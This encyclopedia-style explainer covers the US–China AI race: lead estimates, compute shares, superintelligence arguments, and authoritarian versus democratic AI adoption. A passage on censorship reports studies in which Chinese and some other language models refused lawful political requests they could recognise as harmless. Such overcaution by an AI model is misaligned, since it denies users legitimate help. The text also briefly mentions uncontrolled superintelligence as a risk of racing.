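# The AI race between China and the Western democracies, and the risk of trading safety for speed

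## What is the race between China and the Western democracies about?

"The AI race" usually refers to the competition over artificial intelligence between China and the Western democracies, above all the United States. American politicians, company heads and defence officials have used the phrase since about 2017 to argue for bigger budgets, limits on what China may buy, and lighter rules at home. They reason that China is an authoritarian state building powerful AI quickly, so the democracies must not go slowly. Whether that reasoning is good depends on what the two sides are competing for, how close they are, and what each wants to achieve. Specialists disagree sharply about the last point.

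A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026. Companies train and run these models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. Deployment is putting a model to real use, such as in a product, a hospital or an army. Diffusion is the slower spread of a technology through a whole economy or state after its invention. Safety investment is the money, compute, staff and time that developers spend on making their systems less likely to cause serious harm, including weeks of testing before a release. The belief that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to cut that testing time and a government a reason not to require it.

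### Three contests under one word

The word "race" covers three contests, and a country can win one while losing another.

Companies are competing to build the most capable model. Only a handful can afford the chips, and they measure who is ahead with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks.

China and the Western democracies are also competing to use AI most widely, in factories, offices, clinics and ministries. The best model won't necessarily be the most widely used. The law professors Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that customers also care about cost, speed and reliability, so a cheap model some months behind the best one can still take a large share of the market.

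The race is also about military advantage, which depends on how an army's systems compare with its opponent's when they fight. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said of military AI that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that people intended for it.

Speakers easily shift from one of these contests to another. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", then predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain both economic and military advantages. But speed matters much more in some of these contests than in others. If a developer spends two extra months testing a model, that could be most of its lead in a contest to have the best model on a particular day,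 but it would hardly matter in a contest between countries to rebuild the work of their firms and hospitals around AI over ten or fifteen years.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

American companies had the best models, and published estimates of their lead ran from about three months to nine.

The low end comes from broad benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. This lag is a rough proxy for China's lag behind the United States, because many leading Chinese developers release open weights and most leading American ones do not. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi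 K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model that day, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

The exact number is unreliable because a lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better model. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January.

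The gap looks wider on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its 2026 post on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The highest figure comes from the writer Dan Wang, who gives American labs a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, but this is a judgment with no stated method. All the measured figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the two sides' internal models could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

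The gap in compute is much wider. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), which covers the same Epoch AI data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but it relies on weaker ones. Epoch AI can track these shares through customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

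Wang's estimate that the United States has about seven times China's compute fits those shares. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Neither figure can be exact, because customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips and Chinese companies also use data centres outside China.

The spending gap points the same way. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, set the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 against the $53 billion or so that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over three years. (That is four companies against one, so the ratio flatters the Americans.)

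So an advantage of seven or nine to one in compute has produced a lead of a few months. Chan thinks the lead is this small partly because Chinese engineers have become very good at getting more out of fewer chips. He thinks they have probably also had help from smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He doubts that distillation explains most of it, because Chinese labs publish original work that American researchers take seriously. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over more AI research, each extra chip becomes something like an extra researcher, so the compute gap would matter more with time and the gap in months would matter less.

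### Europe and the other democracies

Countries other than the United States and China, including the European Union's members, Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, together account for roughly 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries control most of the infrastructure it runs on.

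These countries still play a part in the race, though. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. Chinese factories that cannot buy them have to use older equipment, with more waste and at higher cost. Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and compares the positions that countries hold with the ones their governments mention in policy documents. The two often differ. Governments write about the more visible elements, such as large language models and capital investment, and overlook materials, packaging and networking hardware. The number of positions a country holds also depends on whether they are counted by company headquarters or by where the work is done. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland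 have nine recorded positions, while work done in Switzerland accounts for one.

A country that holds a chokepoint does not necessarily decide how it is used. Washington brought Japan and the Netherlands into its restrictions on China against their wishes, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. In 2023 Britain started the Bletchley Park process, a series of international talks on the safety of frontier models. Some American analysts want the democracies to act as a bloc. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that they have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. In most arguments about the race, however, "the Western democracies" currently means the United States. Nearly all the evidence on how competition affects safety comes from American companies and politics, and it may not apply to Germany or Japan.

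### From an industrial plan to a race for superintelligence

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the start of American alarm to that plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned in the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter limits on selling chip-making equipment. In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

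Before ChatGPT, the fear was mostly about industry and weapons in general. Afterward, the race had a specific goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

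The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed much of its meaning. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Denying China chips makes sense if the goal is to reach AGI first, but selling chips to China makes sense if the goal is for everyone to use American technology.

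### What the two powers want

The case for racing to superintelligence starts with the idea that AI as capable as good researchers could do AI research, and so speed up its own improvement. Each improvement could speed up the next until AI was far more capable than any human, which is what "superintelligence" means. A state that got there first, even by a few months, might find ways to disarm its rivals before they caught up, which theorists call a decisive strategic advantage. If all of that is right, second place is worthless and a lead of months is worth almost any sacrifice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) lay out this reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and take its premises seriously, but they still think racing would be a disaster, because it could provoke a war or produce a superintelligence that nobody controls.

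Arbel and Tokson dispute the assumption that whoever is first will stay ahead. They argue that AI knowledge leaks and that a leader who accelerates often speeds up its rivals too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but every competitor could see from the release that the approach was effective. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in the same way. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last, such as those in lithography machines and stealth aircraft, but say that these depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy.

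Self-improving AI is the hard case for people who doubt that a lead of a few months matters. They reply that a lead would become permanent only if the gains kept compounding. Most technologies run into diminishing returns, they argue, and the follower then closes the gap once its own systems begin to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible already, in how heavily AI engineers now depend on AI coding agents. How much a lead of months matters depends on whether the feedback stays strong or fades.

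Chan told the House committee that China's leaders aim to use AI throughout the economy and the state, in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, rather than to reach AGI. He describes several races that China has chosen to enter, as does Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese labs work on efficiency, for instance with designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. They seek wider adoption by giving models away, and downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese companies also put AI into machines, and the robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The government is trying to build almost the whole chip industry within China.

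Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and open weights to both preference and necessity. In July 2026, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model. It planned to publish the model's weights within days. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this was attractive because outsiders would then run the model on their own machines. A company short of computing capacity would favour efficiency and open weights whatever it thought about superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are aiming at AGI. The distinction between preference and necessity matters because, if scarcity is what keeps China on its present course, it could change course once it has more chips.

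Transformer is sceptical of the Americans instead, and treats the race story as partly a lobbying tool. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site.

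This is good evidence about motives but weak evidence about China, because a warning can be correct even if the people giving it profit from it. The companies' interests also differ. The chipmaker Nvidia, which would like to sell to China, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, wants them tighter. Transformer's stronger argument is that the story does not fit what the Chinese government has done.

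### How belief in a race can start one

Scholars of international relations call this trap the security dilemma. One state takes a step that it regards as defensive. Its rival cannot see its intentions, so it treats the step as a threat and responds. The first state takes that response as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe than before. Arbel and Tokson think that the language of racing can produce this result almost by itself, since each side treats one round of investment as evidence that the next is needed.

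Chips are the clearest case so far. According to Chan, the American controls of 2022 and 2023, together with earlier ones on the Chinese company Huawei, shocked the Chinese leadership into putting self-sufficiency first. The American firm Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of it. American officials can now rightly cite this push for self-sufficiency as a sign of China's ambitions. But American fear seems to have sped up the rivalry rather than created it, since China set out in 2014, well before any of these controls, to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

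Talk can also do damage. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

It is therefore important to judge the other side's intentions correctly, but official statements are a shaky basis for doing so. The AI Plus initiative, the Chinese government's main programme for spreading AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has one cautious phrase about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can equally mean AI with many uses. These documents show officials and companies what Beijing will reward, so they are decent evidence of where money and effort will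 go. But Beijing would leave a secret superintelligence project out of them, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that none exists. American officials speak openly about winning but can be vague about the goal. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a slogan for voters and investors, and it doesn't show whether his administration is aiming at AGI, exports or military strength.

A government's actions are harder to fake than its statements. Training a superintelligence by the methods American labs use would take a huge concentration of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Beijing also let Moonshot post its best model in November 2026 for anyone to download, including American competitors. A government that expected the first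 superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have little reason to allow that. The evidence therefore favours Chan's reading for now, but China has only a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its leaders might behave differently if it had a third.

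## Why might an authoritarian state adopt AI faster, or slower, than a democracy?

If Chan is right that China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy and government, its success depends a lot on whether its political system helps or hinders that. In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the rulers, and courts, parliaments and newspapers have little power to stop them. Some analysts think these weak checks let a government adopt AI faster than a democracy can, while others think they make the government bad at noticing whether the AI works.

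The arguments for faster and slower adoption by an authoritarian state could both be right, because adopting AI quickly is different from adopting it effectively. Adoption is quick if little time passes between the decision and the installation, and counting installations measures only this speed. Adoption is effective if the system then does the job better than what it replaced, at a reasonable cost.

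### Orders from above

By early February 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the Longgang district of Shenzhen had installed the model for more than 20,000 civil servants (China Daily, 2025). The Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, told senior city officials to master such models and use them when making decisions (The Star, *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help them*, 2025). *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by late March.

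Two months is very quick for any government. The speed was partly political, since China's leaders were urging local governments to deploy faster (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, so a city could start without a long negotiation over licences.

In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard researcher explains how China's central guidance passes down through local governments. In December 2025, for example, eight ministries issued targets for AI in manufacturing that specified individual production processes in shipbuilding, steel and textiles. Harvard's D^3 Institute, summarising a paper by Chen and Meg Rithmire, describes how Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan in a robot maker to bring the company's machines into local car factories.

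Workers are also less able to block a decision. Many of those in China's richest cities are migrants without local household registration, which determines access to public services. Hao Chen points out that local officials have no formal political responsibility for these migrants, so cities face little pressure to slow down when AI takes their jobs. In a democracy, they could vote against the mayor. It is doubtful that this is an advantage in the long run. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption could accelerate social unrest, and a government that hears little from displaced workers may learn about the problem late.

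### Data and surveillance

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang makes the broadest case for an authoritarian advantage in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*. She compares China with the United Arab Emirates, whose state-funded Falcon model matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures in 2023. The Emirates let companies train models on anonymised hospital records and data from state-backed industries. Both countries have privacy and copyright laws but enforce them laxly where they would hinder the national AI effort. European and American companies face strict compliance rules and a growing number of copyright lawsuits.

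The Emirates is a poor test, though, because it also had plenty of capital, cheap electricity and access to American chips, and any state with those things might have built Falcon. Access to data also has limits, because a government can open its own records to developers more easily than it can make wary companies pool theirs. Chinese companies often choose open-weight models because they can run them privately and keep their data in closed internal systems, according to industry conversations reported in Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*.

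Rulers who fear their own citizens also want a great deal of surveillance, and so are reliable customers for it. Angela Huyue Zhang contrasts this with the European Union, which has banned facial recognition in public spaces with a few narrow exceptions. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe a loop in which the state collects data by watching people and passes it to domestic firms as a kind of subsidy. The firms build better surveillance tools, which collect more data. (Whether surveillance contracts really make Chinese firms more innovative is a question for the economic studies of state direction.)

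Karpa and colleagues weighed this benefit against the harm censorship does to original research. They predicted that China might lead if the next decade of AI depended on large datasets, and that the United States would probably stay ahead if it depended on new ideas. Language models have since become the centre of the field, and they learn mostly from text. Footage from street cameras is of little use in training them, so the surveillance advantage looks narrower now than it did in 2021.

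Even in policing, it is unclear how well the technology works. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that surveillance has made anonymous organising much harder, above all in Xinjiang. Yet recorded incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising, and protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country in 2022. They accept that there might have been even more protest without the cameras. They also stress that China's system relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and police stations that long predate AI. A dictatorship without such a network could buy the same cameras and get much less from them.

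### A city with a deadline

Suppose a national ministry tells a city to have an AI system managing its traffic by 31 December. The system needs data from buses, taxis, police cameras and road sensors to predict jams and adjust the lights.

In the authoritarian version, the mayor's next promotion depends on the ministry, so the mayor signs a contract within weeks. Nobody sues over the cameras, and the system goes live in November. But the taxi companies send incomplete data because they regard it as valuable, and the police keep their own system and share little. Engineers still set the traffic lights by hand at the worst junctions. Everyone involved knows this, but nobody gains by telling the ministry, so the city instead reports how many cameras it has connected. The ministry counts the project as a success and orders other cities to do the same.

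In the democratic version, the ministry may lack the power to give the order and have to offer money instead. The council argues about the cost, a losing bidder challenges the contract, and the privacy regulator asks how long the city will keep pictures of number plates. By 31 December the city has installed nothing. It may get a smaller system the following autumn, or the council may cancel the project, which is a loss if the system was good. But if the city does install it and the lights misbehave, drivers complain to councillors who want their votes, opposition politicians repeat the complaints, and the local newspaper prints them. Democratic cities also waste money on technology, and their mayors also like launching new projects, but more people there have something to gain from exposing a failure and can do so more safely.

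The authoritarian half of this example is close to a real case. *Nothing but symbolic* (Zhang and Mora, 2023) is a five-year case study of a transport system in a large Chinese city, which the paper calls Alpha. The city wanted to break down barriers between public bodies and private companies by combining their transport data, but the system fell short. Officials and companies did what the national plan required while knowing that it would not bring the promised improvements, which Zhang and Mora call symbolic compliance. They blame the central government for expecting technology to solve coordination problems and for giving the city too little freedom to adapt the plan.

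Alpha is only one city, and the study predates the current generation of AI, but the behaviour is common enough that Chinese policy writing has a name for it, "formalism". In *Bureaucratic Avoidance in China's Local Governments*, Hillman and Zhao use the term to cover shirking, feigned compliance and falsification by local leaders. They argue that these leaders are protecting themselves from the stricter discipline, more frequent reporting and more elaborate performance reviews of the past decade. If they are right, the pressure that makes officials install AI quickly also makes their reports less reliable.

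That is a reason to be careful with the success stories of 2025. China Daily (2025), citing local government figures, reported that AI assistants in Shenzhen corrected document formats with over 95% accuracy and cut review time by 90%. Thome found that AI use was still limited to customer and business services, and that many parts of China lacked the compute and energy to go further.

China's leaders sometimes notice when a campaign has gone too far. In October 2025, about eight months after the rush to install DeepSeek, two central agencies published the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines encouraged officials to keep using AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warned agencies against adopting models indiscriminately and urged lower levels of government to share the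 systems of higher ones. An authoritarian government can correct mistakes fairly quickly, as it did here, once its leaders know about them, so much depends on what officials tell them.

### What censorship costs

Censorship can slow AI adoption even before a model is in use. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding shows that internet controls and rules on storing data within China slowed the adoption of cloud computing, which many businesses need in order to use AI. Small firms found it hard to use foreign cloud services, or even to load files hosted abroad. In April 2023 the government proposed that developers of generative AI (models that produce text or images) should verify the truth of their training data, which is impossible for billions of scraped web pages. The government later relaxed some of these rules, so it will give up some control when the drawbacks are large enough.

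Censorship also affects what models will do for their users. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including four leading American and four leading Chinese ones, on 216 political requests, all for lawful and nonviolent activity. The requests varied in setting (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), in whether the user wanted to organise people or only express an opinion, and in whether the user supported or opposed the government. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings.

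The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set abroad. They refused 60% of requests to organise people, against 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the organising supported the government, they refused 54% of requests. Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

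This fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. Rulers have a reason to allow criticism, because it helps them learn about corrupt officials and failing policies. The models are less selective than the censors were. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so the ruler learns less. They refused even though they could tell the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as harmless 95% of the time, while the other sometimes refused the task. Developers may be overcautious because the government could punish them for allowing too much and is unlikely to punish them for allowing too little.

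Models from outside China also refuse political requests. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very high share of questions about political figures when asked in Russian. In the test by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. A study by Meta's Oversight Board, described by the human rights group HRIC (2026), found that ten leading models from several countries refused 34% of requests to criticise politics in restrictive countries and 14% in more permissive ones. These refusals therefore affect users in democracies to some extent too.

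Censorship hinders AI adoption less than it may seem to. A steel mill that wants to predict when a furnace will fail doesn't need information about petitions. Censorship should hinder adoption most in teaching, journalism, law and policy work, where people need frank answers about their own society. Chinese labs have also stayed close to the American frontier despite censorship and far less compute, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that authoritarian rule stifles invention.

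A related argument is that rulers will hold back tools that citizens could use to organise. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, goes further and argues that the Communist Party sees AGI as potentially destabilising, which discourages Chinese technologists from promoting it. Yet the heads of several leading Chinese labs openly say they are aiming for AGI. The refusals by Chinese models are better evidence of the Party's fear, and they suggest that the state restricts particular uses of AI rather than AI as a whole.

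### Courts, crackdowns and long investments

Rebuilding a company around AI takes years of investment, and the owner has to trust that the government won't ruin it halfway through. A company can challenge a bad decision in a country where courts can overrule ministers, but a Chinese company is much less likely to win such a case, and policy can change suddenly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

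These cases make the danger believable, but neither involved a company's use of AI. The nearest evidence is about subsidies. Gray and Gary's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, reports that about a third of the industries that receive Chinese state support get it for only one year, and about a quarter for more than ten. Investors can't tell which group an industry will fall into, so they charge more for capital. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that when Beijing overinvests in a technology, the correction usually comes as a political signal from the top, and outsiders struggle to predict its timing or severity.

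Elections bring sudden changes too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), says the Trump administration has hindered the spread of AI in America much more than it has helped. An American company can at least sue, which limits how much it can lose from a single government decision.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding is the best-known critic of the idea that the country with the best inventions wins. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for a long time, have uses in almost every industry, and need many other inventions before they raise productivity much. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one central engine through shafts and belts. They gained from electricity only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. The benefit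 appeared in American productivity about four decades after the first dynamo. Ding therefore distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to make breakthroughs, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them to ordinary firms.

He goes through the history in an interview with ChinaTalk. Britain pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution because its unusually large number of competent mechanics let it put iron machinery into many trades. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread interchangeable parts through the making of sewing machines, bicycles and much else, and trained mechanical engineers all over the country. The Soviet Union had many scientists and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy was poor at getting computers into ordinary workplaces. Japan took much of the market for consumer electronics and important chip components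 in the 1980s. Its productivity then stalled at about 90% of the American level, partly because its rigid universities trained too few software engineers.

The Japanese case matters most here, because Japan was a democracy. Ding's theory predicts trouble for an authoritarian state only if that state is weak in skills, decentralised institutions and links between universities and firms. Unlike the Soviet Union, China also has private companies that compete fiercely.

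In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) tried to measure how well China and the United States invent technologies and how well they spread them. He sorted dozens of country rankings from the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies, while diffusion capacity included the links between businesses and universities. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to America's 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, about 20 places behind America's 26.9, a gap Ding calls a diffusion deficit. He also found that 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

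All of this predates generative AI, and some of Ding's other figures are older still, including a 2017 ranking of digital access and a 2018 survey of cloud use. Ding also told the senators that China's language models trailed by years, but by late 2026 the gap was only months. That mistake was about innovation, and his theory allows a country to catch up in models while lagging in their use. His view of factories has held up less well. He said Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, but by CSIS's count, China had more than five times as many in operation as the United States in 2024.

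Newer evidence on generative AI is mixed. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, from the Stimson Center (2026), says China may be years ahead in deployment, thanks to top-down policy in ports, power grids and hospitals. The Wire China attributes the low share of Chinese people using generative AI to weak demand, since good, cheap Chinese models are easy to find. Ding still held his position in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), where he describes the competition as a marathon of diffusion. His four-decade delay may be a poor guide, because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot today. But reorganising an insurance company around one takes years, so his argument about skills and reorganisation holds up better than his numbers.

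### How to tell the arguments apart

Each argument predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Argument | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Few bodies can block a decision | Short gaps between an order and an installation, and few cancelled projects |
| The state shares its data and enforces privacy and copyright law loosely | A lead in fields where the state holds the data, such as health, and little lead elsewhere |
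| Rulers want surveillance | Heavy use in policing, without matching use in ordinary offices |
| Officials report false success | Official totals far above independent measures of daily use or time saved |
| Censorship limits models | Weak use in teaching, media and policy work, but not in factories |
| Rulers fear organised citizens | Tight limits on tools for groups, even groups that support the government |
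| Companies lack legal protection and fear crackdowns | Many cheap trials, few long investments, and a drop in spending after each crackdown |
| Skills are too thin | A wide gap between leading firms and small firms in poorer regions |

Finding one of these patterns wouldn't prove that the regime caused it. China has many robots partly because it has many factories, which a democratic China would have too. Poorer inland firms lag behind richer coastal ones in both democracies and authoritarian states.

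*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combines a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with an index that scores democracy from 0 to 10. Each extra point of democracy went with an acceptance score for AI about 0.13 points lower. This difference shrank by roughly two-thirds, to about 0.05 points, after adjusting for income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI. The remaining difference was statistically significant for acceptance, but not for trust in AI. The acceptance result held when China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt were left out, and when the democracy scores came from 2017, before the AI boom. But 47 countries are too few to separate many causes, and people can approve of AI without using it.

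Attitudes toward AI also depend on how much people trust their particular government. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, a 2026 study of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, treats trust in institutions as something a government can use to encourage early adoption of domestic AI. A trusted democratic government could do the same. Regime type also does not fully determine whose technology a country buys. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan found that the United States and China both export AI to democracies and autocracies.

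The effect of regime type is probably hardest to separate from that of administrative capacity. China and the United Arab Emirates are unusual among authoritarian states in having officials who can carry out a complicated technical programme, and writers who argue for an authoritarian advantage nearly always choose one of the two. A fair test would include the many autocracies that cannot supply electricity reliably, and compare each with a democracy of similar income and size. Comparing Chinese cities with one another avoids some of these difficulties and can show whether pressure from above produces useful systems, but it can't show how the same cities would have done under an elected government.

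## Which countries use AI most today?

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of AI use between countries, covering 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3%, according to *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper البيان. Singapore was second, and the United States was 21st.

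| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 29.4% | 31.4% |
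| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newest Japanese figure comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Its other figures match those in the Emirati article, except for the Emirates, where 凤凰网 repeats the first-quarter figure.

China is far down Microsoft's list of countries by AI use. Its rate was 16.4% in early 2026, level with Guatemala and Peru and only one percentage point higher than in the first half of 2025.

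The official Chinese figure is about three times as high. 郑 (2026) reports in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government body, put the number of generative AI users at over 700 million in mid-2026, more than 50% of the population. 王 (2026) calls this figure an estimate in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. CNNIC had counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Huanqiu.

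Private companies that track phone apps get totals in between. QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026 (TechNode, *QuestMobile*, 2026) and 546 million in September (杨, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, 2026). Another tracker, Analysys, found 577 million (김, *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, 2026).

### Why two counts of China disagree

For the first half of 2025, Microsoft put AI use in China at 15.4% and CNNIC put it at 36.5%. The problems behind this gap affect almost every adoption figure.

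The two percentages are shares of different populations. CNNIC counted 515 million users, as reported in Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Dividing 515 million by 0.365 gives 1.41 billion, which is everyone in China, babies included. (TechNode (2025) described the 36.5% as a share of internet users. But China had 1.12 billion of those, according to *China Has over 1.12 Billion Internet Users, Boosting Prowess in Culture, AI*, published by CAS (2025), the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the share would have been 46%.)

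Microsoft divides by the working-age population instead. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) equates 20% of that group with about 195 million people, so the whole group is about 975 million and Microsoft's 15.4% is about 150 million. Because the denominators differ, comparing the percentages understates the disagreement. CNNIC's percentage is 2.4 times Microsoft's, but its number of people is 3.4 times as large.

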